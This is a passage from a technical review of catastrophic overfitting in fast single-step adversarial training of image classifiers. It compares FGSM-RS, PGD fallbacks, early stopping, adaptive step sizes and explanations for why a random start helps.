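| 6/255 | 20.6% | 0.1% | 0.08% | 16.49% |

In both experiments, zero-start FGSM is slightly ahead at 2/255 and 4/255. This would make sense if neither method is near collapse at these radii and the random start only weakens the attack. At 6/255, each method collapsed in one experiment but not in the other. Most likely, 6/255 is close to the limit for both methods on ImageNet, so the seed or a small difference in the set-up decides the result. The set-ups probably did differ, since the 2022 networks were also less accurate on unmodified images at 2/255 and 4/255.

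FGSM-RS training can fail on ImageNet even at a radius of 4/255. When Huang and colleagues used it to train a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs instead of 15, the model's accuracy at that radius was 0.13% under a fifty-step PGD attack. A ResNet-18 also trained for 90 epochs scored 25.70%.

### Which images cause the collapse?

FGSM-RS uses the same step size for every image. Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, suspect that this fixed step is the main cause of catastrophic overfitting. When the loss curves strongly around an image, a full-length step can overshoot the point of highest loss, so the network never trains on the worst perturbations.

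Huang and colleagues tested whether some images are more likely than others to cause collapse. They first trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the recommended settings, and it did not collapse. In each epoch, they recorded the length of the loss gradient at every image's random starting point. They then ranked the images by average gradient length and divided them into ten equal groups. Each class made up 9% to 11% of every group, so differences between classes could not explain the results.

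Next, they trained a new network with a step size of 14/255, large enough to cause a collapse, and plotted the loss around images from the top and bottom groups. The loss became distorted first around the images with the largest gradients, where it peaked in the middle of the epsilon-ball. A long single step does not land there. The loss around the images with the smallest gradients was much less distorted.

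These plots show only that large gradients and early damage are correlated. To test whether large gradients cause the damage, Huang and colleagues trained some networks on the 20%, 30% or 40% of images with the largest gradients and others on the 20%, 30% or 40% with the smallest, all for the same number of steps. None collapsed with the recommended step size at a radius of 8/255. As the step size grew, the networks trained on large-gradient images collapsed first.

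This is fairly strong evidence, because the networks being compared were trained on the same number of images, the same number of times. The linear approximation suggests a reason. The sign step moves pixels by the same amount regardless of the gradient's size, so it raises the loss more on images with large gradients. This leaves more loss for training to remove at exactly the points where the step lands.

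Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, reach a similar conclusion after grouping images by the network's confidence in the correct class. They find that low-confidence images contribute most to catastrophic overfitting. The two groups of images probably overlap, since the cross-entropy loss tends to have larger gradients when that confidence is low.

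If a few sensitive images cause the collapse, shortening the step for those images should be enough to prevent it. Huang and colleagues gave image i its own step size,

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\gamma}{c + \sqrt{v_i}},$$

where vᵢ is a running average of the squared length of the image's gradient, and γ and c are constants. On CIFAR-10 they set c to 0.01 and γ/c to 16/255. An image with almost no gradient then gets a step of 16/255, one with a typical gradient length of 0.01 gets 8/255, and one with a length of 0.03 gets 4/255.

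With this change, FGSM-RS no longer collapsed on the WideResNet-28-10, even though the average step of 10.8/255 was longer than the fixed step of 8/255 in the comparison. The collapse therefore depends on which images receive long steps, not just on the average step length.

Their full method, ATAS, also replaces the random start with the perturbation that the same image received in the previous epoch. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a radius of 16/255, it reached 21.09% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to the 23.34% of PGD-10 training. The adaptive step explains only part of this result, because ATTA, an otherwise similar method with a fixed step of 4/255, also avoided collapse and scored 17.02%.

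### Choosing a step size

The recommended step of 1.25 times the radius was found for one kind of network on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, and it does not generally carry over to other settings. Increasing the step also risks losing much more robust accuracy than it can gain. In the original experiment, raising the step from 8/255 to 10/255 added two percentage points of robust accuracy, but raising it further to 12/255 reduced robust accuracy to zero.

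On an untested dataset or a larger network, it is therefore safer to start with a step no longer than the radius and to lengthen it only if robust accuracy against PGD holds up over several seeds. A shorter step can help in difficult cases, though it does not guarantee success. When N-FGSM had problems on SVHN with a WideResNet-28-10 at radii of 10/255 and 12/255, de Jorge and colleagues found that shortening the step worked better than adding more noise. At radii where even zero-start FGSM is stable, such as 2/255 on ImageNet, the step size matters less and the random start may be unnecessary.

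Later methods adjust these settings. N-FGSM widens the noise and drops the clipping. ATAS sets the step size for each image from its gradient. DDG, by Zhao and colleagues, scales each image's perturbation according to the network's confidence in the correct class.

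## What happens when training runs longer?

The FGSM-RS recipe for CIFAR-10 lasts 15 to 30 epochs, while PGD training often lasts 100 or 200. At a radius of 8/255, running FGSM-RS longer with the recommended settings usually ends in catastrophic overfitting, although before the collapse the networks can become more robust than those from the short recipe.

### Twenty-five runs of up to 100 epochs

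In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM-RS, using 25 random seeds. They planned 100 epochs per run, with a piecewise learning rate that started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 50 and again at epoch 75. When a run collapsed, they stopped it and recorded the epoch and the best standard and robust accuracy it had reached.

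All 25 runs failed by epoch 70, before the second cut in the learning rate. The true chance of completing such a run is therefore probably below about 11%.

The runs that collapsed before epoch 50 had trained only at the high learning rate, and they did worse than the 30-epoch recipe with its cyclic learning rate. The runs that lasted past the first learning rate cut consistently did better than that recipe, even though they collapsed soon afterwards. The comparison slightly favors the long runs because it uses each one's best point in training.

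The short schedule therefore protects robustness but also limits it. Later in the same paper, Li and colleagues found a way to continue training past the collapses, and robust accuracy rose from 46.14% to 48.43%, which gives an idea of how much robustness the short schedule loses.

### Schedule and step size

Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the cyclic learning rate schedule can work as "implicit early stopping". They were explaining why their PGD-2 training had not collapsed when another group's had, but the same reasoning applies to FGSM-RS. The learning rate reaches zero at a fixed epoch, so the weights stop changing whether or not a collapse is near. This lowers the risk of collapse but doesn't remove it, since one of the 30-epoch runs that Li and colleagues examined collapsed around epoch 26.

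Li and colleagues suspect that networks overfit to the single-step attack more easily when the learning rate is small. That would fit a collapse under a schedule that spends dozens of epochs at a low rate, but training can also collapse without one. In another of their long runs, FGSM-RS collapsed after about 15,000 batches of 128 images, around epoch 38 and well before the first cut in the learning rate.

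Two experiments with GradAlign, a gradient-alignment penalty, suggest that the schedule matters as well as the number of epochs. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, who introduced the penalty, added it to zero-start FGSM training and saw no collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs. When de Jorge and colleagues used it with a long schedule designed for PGD training, they had to make it about three times as strong as the default to prevent a collapse.

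A shorter attack step also helps. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli trained for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. At a radius of 8/255, FGSM-RS collapsed whenever the step was larger than the radius, a range that includes the recommended 1.25 times the radius. With a step equal to the radius, it trained for all 200 epochs without collapsing. At a radius of 16/255, it collapsed with any step larger than half the radius.

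These runs had twice as many epochs as the ones Li and colleagues planned, but they used batches of 256 images instead of 128, so both schedules allow about 39,000 weight updates. If Li and colleagues used the recommended step, the shorter step is the most likely reason Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli could finish their runs, though the larger batches may have contributed.

Training longer did not improve robust accuracy, even when the run avoided catastrophic overfitting. With the step size equal to the perturbation radius, Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli report 43.57% robust accuracy for FGSM-RS. Wong and colleagues had reached 44.01% with the same step size in only 30 epochs.

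*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021) also found that longer schedules make FGSM-RS collapse more often, according to de Jorge and colleagues. The collapse that Huang and colleagues saw in a 90-epoch ImageNet run fits this pattern, as does the wide variation between seeds in the FastAT Benchmark's 100-epoch CIFAR-10 runs.

### Collapse and recovery within a few batches

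Researchers usually test a network once per epoch, or about every 390 batches on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues studied two 30-epoch runs of FGSM-RS with the cyclic schedule. In the once-per-epoch tests, one run stayed robust to the end and the other collapsed around epoch 26. They also measured test accuracy every ten batches over the last five epochs.

The more frequent measurements showed that the successful run had collapsed too. Its accuracy against PGD dropped suddenly, then recovered within a few batches, too quickly for a test at the end of the epoch to detect the drop. The other run's accuracy dropped in the same way but never recovered.

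Li and colleagues conclude that FGSM-RS works because it can recover from catastrophic overfitting, not because it avoids it. Two runs are enough to show that a network can briefly lose its robustness during training and still be robust at the end, but not that every successful run goes through a collapse.

The collapsed network recovered its robustness within a few batches, whereas a network trained only on unmodified images needs many epochs of adversarial training to become robust. Li and colleagues infer that a newly collapsed network is quite different from an ordinary non-robust one. It seems to keep most of what it has learned about resisting attacks, and it can use this again once the training attack finds harmful perturbations.

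Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli followed a collapse that did not reverse itself. They used zero-start FGSM training, resumed it from a copy of the network saved shortly before the collapse, and tested the network repeatedly over the next four epochs, each of 196 batches. They saw three stages:

- **Up to batch 140**, the network was robust, and long steps in the FGSM direction fooled it more often than short ones.
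- **From batch 140 to batch 392**, accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack fell to zero. Accuracy against FGSM steps of every length rose, so the FGSM direction had become almost useless to an attacker.
- **After batch 392**, the gradient with respect to the image grew rapidly. Short steps in the FGSM direction became more effective than long ones, and a step of about 20% of the full length did the most damage.

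In the last stage, the full-length step passes over the region where the network fails and lands on a point that the network classifies correctly. Training on that point does not correct the failures in between. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli think this is why such a network rarely recovers on its own.

### Switching to PGD after a drop

If a collapsed network needs only a few batches of effective attacks to recover, a trainer can supply them. Li and colleagues built their fix on this idea:

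1. Set aside some images for validation, and train on the rest with FGSM-RS.
2. Every 20 batches, measure accuracy against PGD on a random batch of validation images.
3. If it has fallen by more than ten percentage points since the last check, train with ten-step PGD for the next 20 batches.
4. Return to FGSM-RS once the network has recovered.

To test whether the PGD batches were enough without a random start, they first added them to zero-start FGSM training on the 100-epoch piecewise schedule. The network collapsed several times, recovered each time and ended up robust. Adding the random start made collapses much rarer. They kept it because fewer collapses mean fewer of the slower PGD batches.

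The table shows their results for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, with PGD-50-10 as the test attack. The PGD training in the first row and the version with the fallback both used the piecewise schedule and early stopping.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.43% | 51.74 ± 0.17% | 166.5 |
| FGSM-RS, 30 epochs, cyclic | 83.41% | 46.14 ± 0.08% | 12.4 |
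| FGSM-RS with PGD fallback | 83.54% | 48.43 ± 0.14% | 28.3 |
| Fallback method, then PGD | 83.18% | 53.09 ± 0.11% | 40.7 |

The fallback closed about 40% of the gap between FGSM-RS and PGD training and left standard accuracy unchanged. It took more than twice as long as the short recipe, mostly because it ran for more epochs, but PGD training took almost six times as long as the fallback. The remaining gap of 3.3 points probably comes from training on a weaker attack.

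Li and colleagues tested whether a network that recovers with the help of PGD learns to resist only PGD. They attacked a network immediately after a recovery. Its accuracy was 39.41% under a fifty-step PGD attack with ten restarts, 41.05% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different loss function, and 38.68% under FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction and is also part of AutoAttack. The similar scores suggest that the recovery was real. However, the accuracies in the table come from PGD alone, and AutoAttack would probably lower them by a few points.

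The last row of the table comes from a two-stage method. For the first 70 epochs, the network trains with FGSM-RS and the fallback at a radius of 4/255. It then trains with PGD at 8/255 for fewer than ten epochs, around the second cut in the learning rate. The resulting network was 1.4 points more robust than one trained with PGD throughout, and training took a quarter of the time. The smaller radius in the first stage explains only part of the gain, since PGD training with the same change of radius reached 52.14%.

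The fallback is probably rarely needed in that first stage. In Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's 200-epoch runs, even zero-start FGSM training did not collapse at radii up to 5/255. A version without monitoring might therefore work about as well at 4/255, although Li and colleagues do not report one.

The fallback helped most on CIFAR-10, where it raised the robust accuracy of a WideResNet-34-10 from 46.36% to 51.01%. On CIFAR-100, the same architecture improved only from 27.50% to 28.61%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a ResNet-50 scored 19.96% without the fallback and 20.05% with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

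The short recipe did not collapse on the wide network in these tests, but it did in Huang and colleagues' experiments with the similar WideResNet-28-10. Small differences in the set-up may determine whether a wide network collapses within 30 epochs.

### Stopping before the collapse

Wong and colleagues had already proposed a simpler safeguard, which is to stop training when a collapse begins and keep the network from just before it. After each epoch, their program runs a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images and ends training if accuracy against it has suddenly dropped.

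This check adds almost no computation. An epoch of FGSM-RS computes two gradients for each of about 390 batches, and the check adds only a handful for one batch. With a batch of 128 images, the accuracy estimate has a standard error of about four percentage points when accuracy is near 40%. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 40% to zero, but not a gradual decline of one or two points.

Wong and colleagues used the check to get robust models from two versions of FGSM training that otherwise end with no robustness. The table compares them with the recommended FGSM-RS recipe, which did not need the check.

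| Training method | Stopped early? | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero start, step 8/255 | No | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| Zero start, step 8/255 | Yes | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | No | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | Yes | 70.93% | 40.38% | 8.8 |
| FGSM-RS, step 10/255 | No | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |

The rescued networks are clearly robust, but about six to seven points less so than the FGSM-RS network. They are also about 13 points less accurate on unmodified images, which means roughly 1,300 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images.

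The cyclic schedule probably explains much of this loss. Judging by the training times, the rescued runs stopped on average around epoch 19 with the zero start and epoch 22 with the long step, when the learning rate was still roughly half its peak or higher. A network usually gains much of its final accuracy while the rate falls towards zero, and these networks missed most of that phase. Similarly, in the piecewise runs of Li and colleagues, networks did worse than the short recipe if they collapsed before the first learning rate cut and better if they collapsed after it.

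Andriushchenko and Flammarion found a similar pattern over a wide range of radii. At a radius of 16/255, early stopping raised the robust accuracy of FGSM-RS from zero to 22.24%, but PGD-10 training reached 30.65% with the same stopping rule. Standard accuracy often fell sharply, which they concluded limits the usefulness of early stopping.

The check also has to use a strong enough attack. Pan tested a collapsing network with three PGD steps of 2/255 each, and its measured robust accuracy rose to 86% while its accuracy under ten steps fell sharply. Three steps of that size can change a pixel value by at most 6/255, and the network had learned to resist such weak attacks.

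Even a ten-step attack does not always reveal a collapse. One collapsed run of Pan's own training method kept 59% accuracy on validation images under a ten-step attack, but on the test set it scored only 25.6% under a fifty-step attack and about 7.5% under AutoAttack. Anyone who uses a quick check during training still needs to run a stronger test on the finished network.

### Robust overfitting

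Long runs also suffer from robust overfitting, a slower problem in which robust accuracy on test images declines while the network keeps improving on its training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter, who had introduced FGSM-RS, described it in 2020 in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*. It occurs in PGD training too, so a weak training attack is not the cause.

Measuring accuracy against PGD on both training and test images distinguishes the two problems. After catastrophic overfitting, a network fails against PGD on both sets, because it has overfitted to the attack used in training. A network with robust overfitting still resists PGD on the training images but does worse on new ones, because it has overfitted to the data. Wong and colleagues could therefore detect catastrophic overfitting with training images, while detecting robust overfitting requires images that the network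 has not trained on.

De Jorge and colleagues observed robust overfitting without a collapse in N-FGSM, their single-step method with wider noise and no clipping. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with both the short schedule from the FGSM-RS recipe and the long schedule from Rice, Wong and Kolter. They also trained GradAlign on both schedules, after strengthening its penalty to prevent a collapse. The table gives accuracy against PGD-50-10.

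| Method | Short schedule, final network | Long schedule, best network | Long schedule, final network |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 48.12% | 48.48% | 36.56% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 48.14% | 47.86% | 36.17% |

Both methods' robust accuracy fell about 12 percentage points from its peak by the end of the longer training run. Standard accuracy rose two to three points over the same period, so a test on unmodified images would again have missed the decline. De Jorge and colleagues also checked the whole N-FGSM run for a hidden collapse and recovery like the one Li and colleagues had seen, and found none.

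The best networks from the long runs were hardly better than those from the short ones. Li and colleagues, by contrast, obtained a gain of 2.3 points for FGSM-RS with the fallback. N-FGSM already scored about 48% on the short schedule, so it may have had less to gain from extra epochs. Some of Li and colleagues' improvement may also have come from the PGD batches themselves.

Stopping early helps against both robust overfitting and collapse, but for different reasons and with different drawbacks. In robust overfitting, accuracy on new images typically peaks a few epochs after the learning rate is cut and then declines. Keeping the version of the network saved at that peak loses almost nothing, because the network has already benefited from the lower rate. A collapse can come at any time, and if it comes before the rate is cut, stopping early leaves the network undertrained. With FGSM-RS at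 the recommended step size, collapse usually comes before robust overfitting.

### The weights during a collapse

Pan studied in detail what a collapse does to a network's weights. The study used zero-start FGSM training, not FGSM-RS, so its findings may not fully apply to training with a random start. The network was trained on CIFAR-10 under the FastAT Benchmark's rules and collapsed between epochs 19 and 21 with each of three seeds.

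Accuracy against a ten-step PGD attack, measured once per epoch, fell from 45% to 0.5% between two consecutive tests. Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that the collapse took about 75 batches, or roughly a fifth of an epoch. The running average of the weights stayed robust throughout, and accuracy on unmodified images kept rising.

The similarity between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack, where 1 means identical, gave a warning shortly before the collapse. It fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and robust accuracy dropped only afterward. No statistic that Pan computed once per epoch gave a reliable warning.

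Images became vulnerable at different times. Among 1,000 validation images, 16% of those the network initially classified correctly under attack failed at least 100 batches before the typical image did. The network had tended to favour the correct class by only a small margin on these images. In a second run with a different seed, the images failed in a somewhat similar order, so the order depends partly on the images themselves.

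To find out why training does not correct the problem, Pan compared the ordinary weights w with their running average w̄ at 12 points before and after the collapse. At each point, Pan tested a series of networks on the straight line between the two:

$$w(t) = \bar{w} + t\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

At t = 0 the network has the averaged weights, and at t = 1 it has the ordinary ones. For each value of t, Pan computed a new single-step attack and measured the training loss and the accuracy against PGD. After the collapse, moving from t = 0 to t = 1 removed 69% to 77% of the robustness, with the steepest drop at t between about 0.6 and 0.8. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every line.

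Gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that affect the training loss, so if the loss is almost flat between a robust network and a collapsed one, it does little to keep the network robust. Pan concludes that the weights drift out of the robust region because leaving it barely raises the training loss.

The loss may be less flat than 7.5% suggests. The benchmark uses strong label smoothing, so with ten classes the loss ranges only from roughly 1.5 for an ideal network to 2.3 for one that guesses at random, and a 7.5% change is a sizeable part of that range. The lines also start from the averaged weights, so they do not directly show how the loss of the ordinary weights changed during the collapse. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 2020 experiment, accuracy against FGSM doubled when the network collapsed, which suggests that the training loss can fall considerably once the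 collapse is under way.

The network's batch normalization layers store statistics about the values that pass through them, and these statistics do not fit the averaged weights. Pan therefore recomputed them from 4,096 training images before each test of the averaged network. Without this step, the averaged network performs no better than chance.

Because the averaged weights stay robust, Pan tried resetting the ordinary weights to them when validation accuracy against PGD fell more than eight points below its best value. This worked for Pan's own method, which adds two terms to the loss to keep the network's outputs on clean and attacked images similar. That method collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10 without the resets, but all four runs with them ended with about 50% accuracy under AutoAttack.

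Resetting did not help zero-start FGSM training, which reached 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as the benchmark had obtained with averaged weights and no resets. When Pan removed the limit on resets, the rule reset the weights 68 times in 100 epochs and the result was no better. Pan attributes this to a consistent drift of the weights in zero-start training, which gradually pulls the average along.

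Li and colleagues did rescue zero-start training by using PGD for a few batches after each drop. They checked for drops every 20 batches, whereas Pan checked once per epoch, and they also changed the attack. A reset restores the network to a robust state, but it then trains against the same single-step attack that it has just learned to evade. PGD finds perturbations that still fool the collapsed network, so the training loss rises and moves the weights back towards robustness. Pan did not try the reset with FGSM-RS, where the random start might make repeated collapses less frequent.

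## Why does a random start help?

FGSM-RS uses its random noise η both to set the point where it computes the gradient and as part of the perturbation that the network trains on. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli report in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* that training fails if either use of the noise is removed, so a full explanation has to cover both.

Researchers proposed four explanations in 2020. The random start might vary the training perturbations more, shorten them, smooth the loss that the attack is designed to raise, or help the network recover from a collapse.

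### More varied perturbations

With zero-start FGSM, the network trains only on perturbations at the corners of the ε-ball, and Wong and colleagues suggest that it learns to resist only those. They attacked a robust network and a collapsed one with PGD and plotted how much each pixel value changed. Most changes were close to the limit of ε on the robust network, but more of them were between zero and the limit on the collapsed one, a range that zero-start training doesn't cover.

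The plot is consistent with the explanation but does not establish what causes the collapse. Whatever the cause, a collapsed network resists perturbations at the corners it trained on, so PGD is likely to find perturbations that fool it elsewhere.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether a network needs to train on perturbations from inside the ball. They trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 at a radius of 8/255 and moved every entry of each final perturbation to −ε or ε, so this network also trained only on corners. Over five seeds, its robust accuracy was 50.64 ± 0.23%, compared with 50.48 ± 0.20% for ordinary PGD-10 training and zero for zero-start FGSM. Training at the corners is therefore harmless if the attack finds corners where the loss is high, and ten steps do this more reliably than one.

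A single-step attack might still need variety to make up for its weakness. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli tested this by starting each pixel's perturbation at −ε or +ε. After a step of ε and clipping, each perturbation is −ε, 0 or ε. R+FGSM, the 2017 method that starts at ±ε/2 and takes a step of ε/2, produces the same three values. The table shows their results on MNIST over five seeds.

| Start | Step size | Final values | Robust accuracy |
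|---|---|---|---|
| ±ε/2 (R+FGSM) | 0.5ε | −ε, 0, ε | 31.83 ± 25.36% |
| ±ε | ε | −ε, 0, ε | 80.64 ± 2.22% |
| ±ε | 1.5ε | −ε, −ε/2, ε/2, ε | 85.44 ± 2.1% |
| Uniform from −ε to ε (FGSM-RS) | ε | Whole range | 86.11 ± 1.4% |

Wong and colleagues had attributed the failure of R+FGSM to its having only three possible values, but the method in the second row has the same three values and works. If the start does not affect the gradient's signs, the values also occur in the same proportions, and the two methods differ only in where they compute the gradient. The method in the second row computes it twice as far from the image. On CIFAR-10, starts at ±ε with a step of 1.5ε reached 42.72%, and FGSM-RS with a step of ε reached 42.69%.

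Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also separated the effect of varied perturbations from the effect of where the gradient is computed. They drew two random perturbations for each image and started the step at the first, but computed the gradient at a mixture of the two. Giving more weight to the second made the network collapse earlier, even though repeated perturbations of the same image still differed from each other about as much. Variety alone therefore does not prevent a collapse, and it also seems to matter that the gradient is computed at the point where the step begins.

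### Shorter perturbations

Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start works mainly by making perturbations shorter. They measure the Euclidean length ‖δ‖₂, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For an image with d pixel values, a zero-start perturbation has length √d · ε, the greatest possible in the epsilon-ball. Their Lemma 1 gives a limit for FGSM-RS with any step size α between 0 and 2ε:

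$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2^2} \;=\; \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

The formula comes from averaging the square of a single entry. As in the earlier calculation of the average displacement, a share α/(2ε) of the entries end on the boundary, and the rest are spread evenly between α − ε and ε in the gradient's direction. The mean square is therefore

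$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\left(\alpha\,\varepsilon^2+\int_{\alpha-\varepsilon}^{\varepsilon}s^2\,ds\right) \;=\; -\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}.$$

Adding up all d entries and taking the square root gives the right-hand side of the lemma. The inequality holds because an average is never larger than the square root of the average of the squares. With thousands of pixel values, the two sides are almost equal.

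For a radius of 8, in units of 1/255, the root-mean-square size of an entry is:

| Step size α | Root-mean-square entry | Squared length compared with zero-start FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (noise only) | 4.6 | 33% |
| 8 (ε) | 6.5 | 67% |
| 10 (1.25ε) | 7.1 | 79% |
| 16 (2ε) | 8.0 | 100% |

A second-order Taylor expansion shows why length might matter:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta$$

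Here g is the gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. FGSM ignores the quadratic term, which is at most ½λ‖δ‖₂² if λ is the largest curvature in any direction. This bound is proportional to the square of the perturbation's length, and at the recommended step size it is 21% lower than for zero-start FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion leave out the factor ½, which does not affect their argument.

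ReLU networks have kinks where second derivatives do not exist, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion also measured the error of the linear approximation directly. They took perturbations at the corners of the epsilon-ball and set some entries to zero, which shortens a perturbation without reducing its largest entry. Over 512 CIFAR-10 images, the approximation was more accurate for shorter perturbations, on both a standard and a PGD-trained ResNet-18. Its error was much larger for FGSM perturbations than for random ones.

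If perturbation length is what matters, zero-start FGSM with a shorter step should do as well as FGSM-RS. At the recommended step size, FGSM-RS perturbations have the same average length as those from a zero-start step of about 7/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, using early stopping and five seeds.

| Training method | Step size | Robust accuracy |
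|---|---|---|
| Zero-start FGSM | 8/255 | 36.35 ± 1.74% |
| Zero-start FGSM | 7/255 | 45.35 ± 0.48% |
| FGSM-RS | 10/255 | 45.60 ± 0.19% |

Shortening the zero-start step by a single brightness level removed almost all of the gap. Single-step training can therefore reach this level of robustness without a random start. However, early stopping hides any later collapse, so the comparison does not show that the two methods are equally stable.

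Results at other radii suggest that shorter perturbations alone do not explain why a random start helps. Without early stopping, zero-start training worked only up to a radius of 6/255. It failed at 7/255, where it produces the same perturbations as a 7/255 step inside a radius of 8/255. FGSM-RS worked up to 9/255 on the same schedule. By the formula in Lemma 1, its perturbations at that radius have a root-mean-square entry of 8.0/255, so they are longer than the zero-start perturbations that failed at 7/255.

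### Is length enough?

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli's 200-epoch runs on CIFAR-10 provide a more direct comparison. In one experiment, they stretched each FGSM-RS perturbation to the same length as a zero-start one. In another, they kept the random start but did not clip the result. All the runs below used a radius of 8/255. The middle column is calculated without accounting for the limits on pixel values at black and white.

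| Training perturbation | Root-mean-square entry (units of 1/255) | Collapsed? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero start, step 5/255 | 5.0 | No |
| Zero start, step 6/255 | 6.0 | Yes |
| FGSM-RS, step 8/255 | 6.5 | No |
| Zero start, step 7/255 | 7.0 | Yes |
| Zero start, step 8/255 | 8.0 | Yes |
| FGSM-RS, step 6/255, stretched | 8.0 | No |
| FGSM-RS, step 8/255, stretched | 8.0 | Yes |
| Random start, step 8/255, no clipping | 9.2 | No |

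No single perturbation length separates the runs that collapsed from those that did not. The zero-start run with a 7/255 step, which had looked as good as FGSM-RS with early stopping, ended with 0.03% robust accuracy. The runs without clipping had the longest perturbations in the table and did not collapse. They also did better than ordinary FGSM-RS with the same step, with the best network from each run averaging 47.56% over five seeds, compared with 43.57%.

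Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli conclude from the stretched perturbations that direction matters as well as length. A perturbation still points mostly in the direction of its random start after a short step, but more in the direction of the gradient's signs after a long one. At a radius of 12/255, training with stretched perturbations was stable with steps of up to half the radius but collapsed with steps of three quarters of it.

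Training a network on perturbations close to pure noise is safer but improves its robustness less. At an epsilon of 8/255, stretched perturbations from a 2/255 step gave about 34% robust accuracy, while those from a 6/255 step reached 43.8% at their best. Stretching also pushes some entries outside the epsilon-ball, to almost 11/255 with the 6/255 step, so the experiment changes more than the direction of the perturbations.

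Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the linear approximation was less accurate for FGSM perturbations than for random ones, which is consistent with the importance of direction. Their broader idea, that single-step training works while the linear approximation is good, is therefore better supported than their claim that the random start simply shortens the perturbation.

Their Taylor argument also expands the loss around the unmodified image, whereas FGSM-RS computes its gradient at the random start. The error of the step should depend on the distance from that start to the final perturbation. The same kind of averaging gives a root-mean-square distance per pixel value of

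$$\sqrt{\alpha^2-\frac{\alpha^3}{3\varepsilon}},$$

or 7.6/255 at the recommended step size. The squared distance is then only 9% smaller than for zero-start FGSM, instead of 21%. Without clipping and with a step of ε, it is no smaller at all, so the stability of that version must have another cause.

### A smoother loss for the attack

In *Efficient Robust Training via Backward Smoothing*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2020) looked for the cause in the point where the algorithm computes the gradient. Any gradient method can overshoot if its step is too long for the curvature of the function. A multi-step attack can avoid this by taking small steps, but a single-step attack needs a step close to ε so that the network trains on perturbations as large as those it will face in testing.

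One way to make long steps safer is randomized smoothing, a technique from optimization theory that replaces a function with its average over random shifts. For the inner maximization problem, the smoothed loss is

$$\bar{\ell}(\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta+\varepsilon\,\xi),\,y\big)\Big],\qquad \xi_i\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-1,1).$$

Averaging the loss over random shifts flattens narrow peaks and dips, so a longer step is less likely to overshoot. Computing the average would take too long, but the gradient at one randomly shifted point is an unbiased estimate of the averaged loss's gradient. Taking a single step from δ = 0 with one random shift and clipping the result gives FGSM-RS.

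In support, Chen and colleagues measured how much each training attack raised the loss on CIFAR-10. With a zero start, the attack eventually lowered the loss, making the training images easier than the originals. With a random start, it raised the loss almost as much as PGD did, apart from occasional failures. These results describe the collapse more than they explain it, since a network that has learned to evade FGSM should have a lower loss under attack.

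The other, more specific measurement was of the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which measures the strongest upward curvature, during training. It was generally smaller at randomly perturbed images than at the originals. The Hessian of an average is the average of the Hessians, so this implies that the smoothed loss curves less sharply. However, the network was trained with a single-step version of TRADES, a 2019 method that penalizes changes in the network's output under attack, not with FGSM-RS.

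If smoothing is why a random start helps, more noise should also allow longer steps. FGSM-RS cannot widen its noise beyond the epsilon-ball, so Chen and colleagues chose the start differently. Their method, backward smoothing, picks a random target near the network's output for the original image, then takes one gradient step to find a perturbation that moves the output towards that target. The curvature was even lower at these starts. Their tuned step size was 8/255, compared with 6/255 for single-step TRADES from an ordinary random start.

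On CIFAR-10, backward smoothing reached 52.50% robust accuracy against a 100-step PGD attack, while a two-step version of TRADES that took the same 164 minutes to train reached 48.78%. This is good evidence that the choice of start matters, but weaker evidence that smoothing is the reason, because a start based on the network's output is also more informative than noise.

N-FGSM later tested the smoothing explanation more directly. Doubling its noise range allowed longer steps, as the explanation predicts. The MNIST results also fit the explanation, since starting at ±ε worked much better than starting at ±ε/2, even though the final perturbations had the same values.

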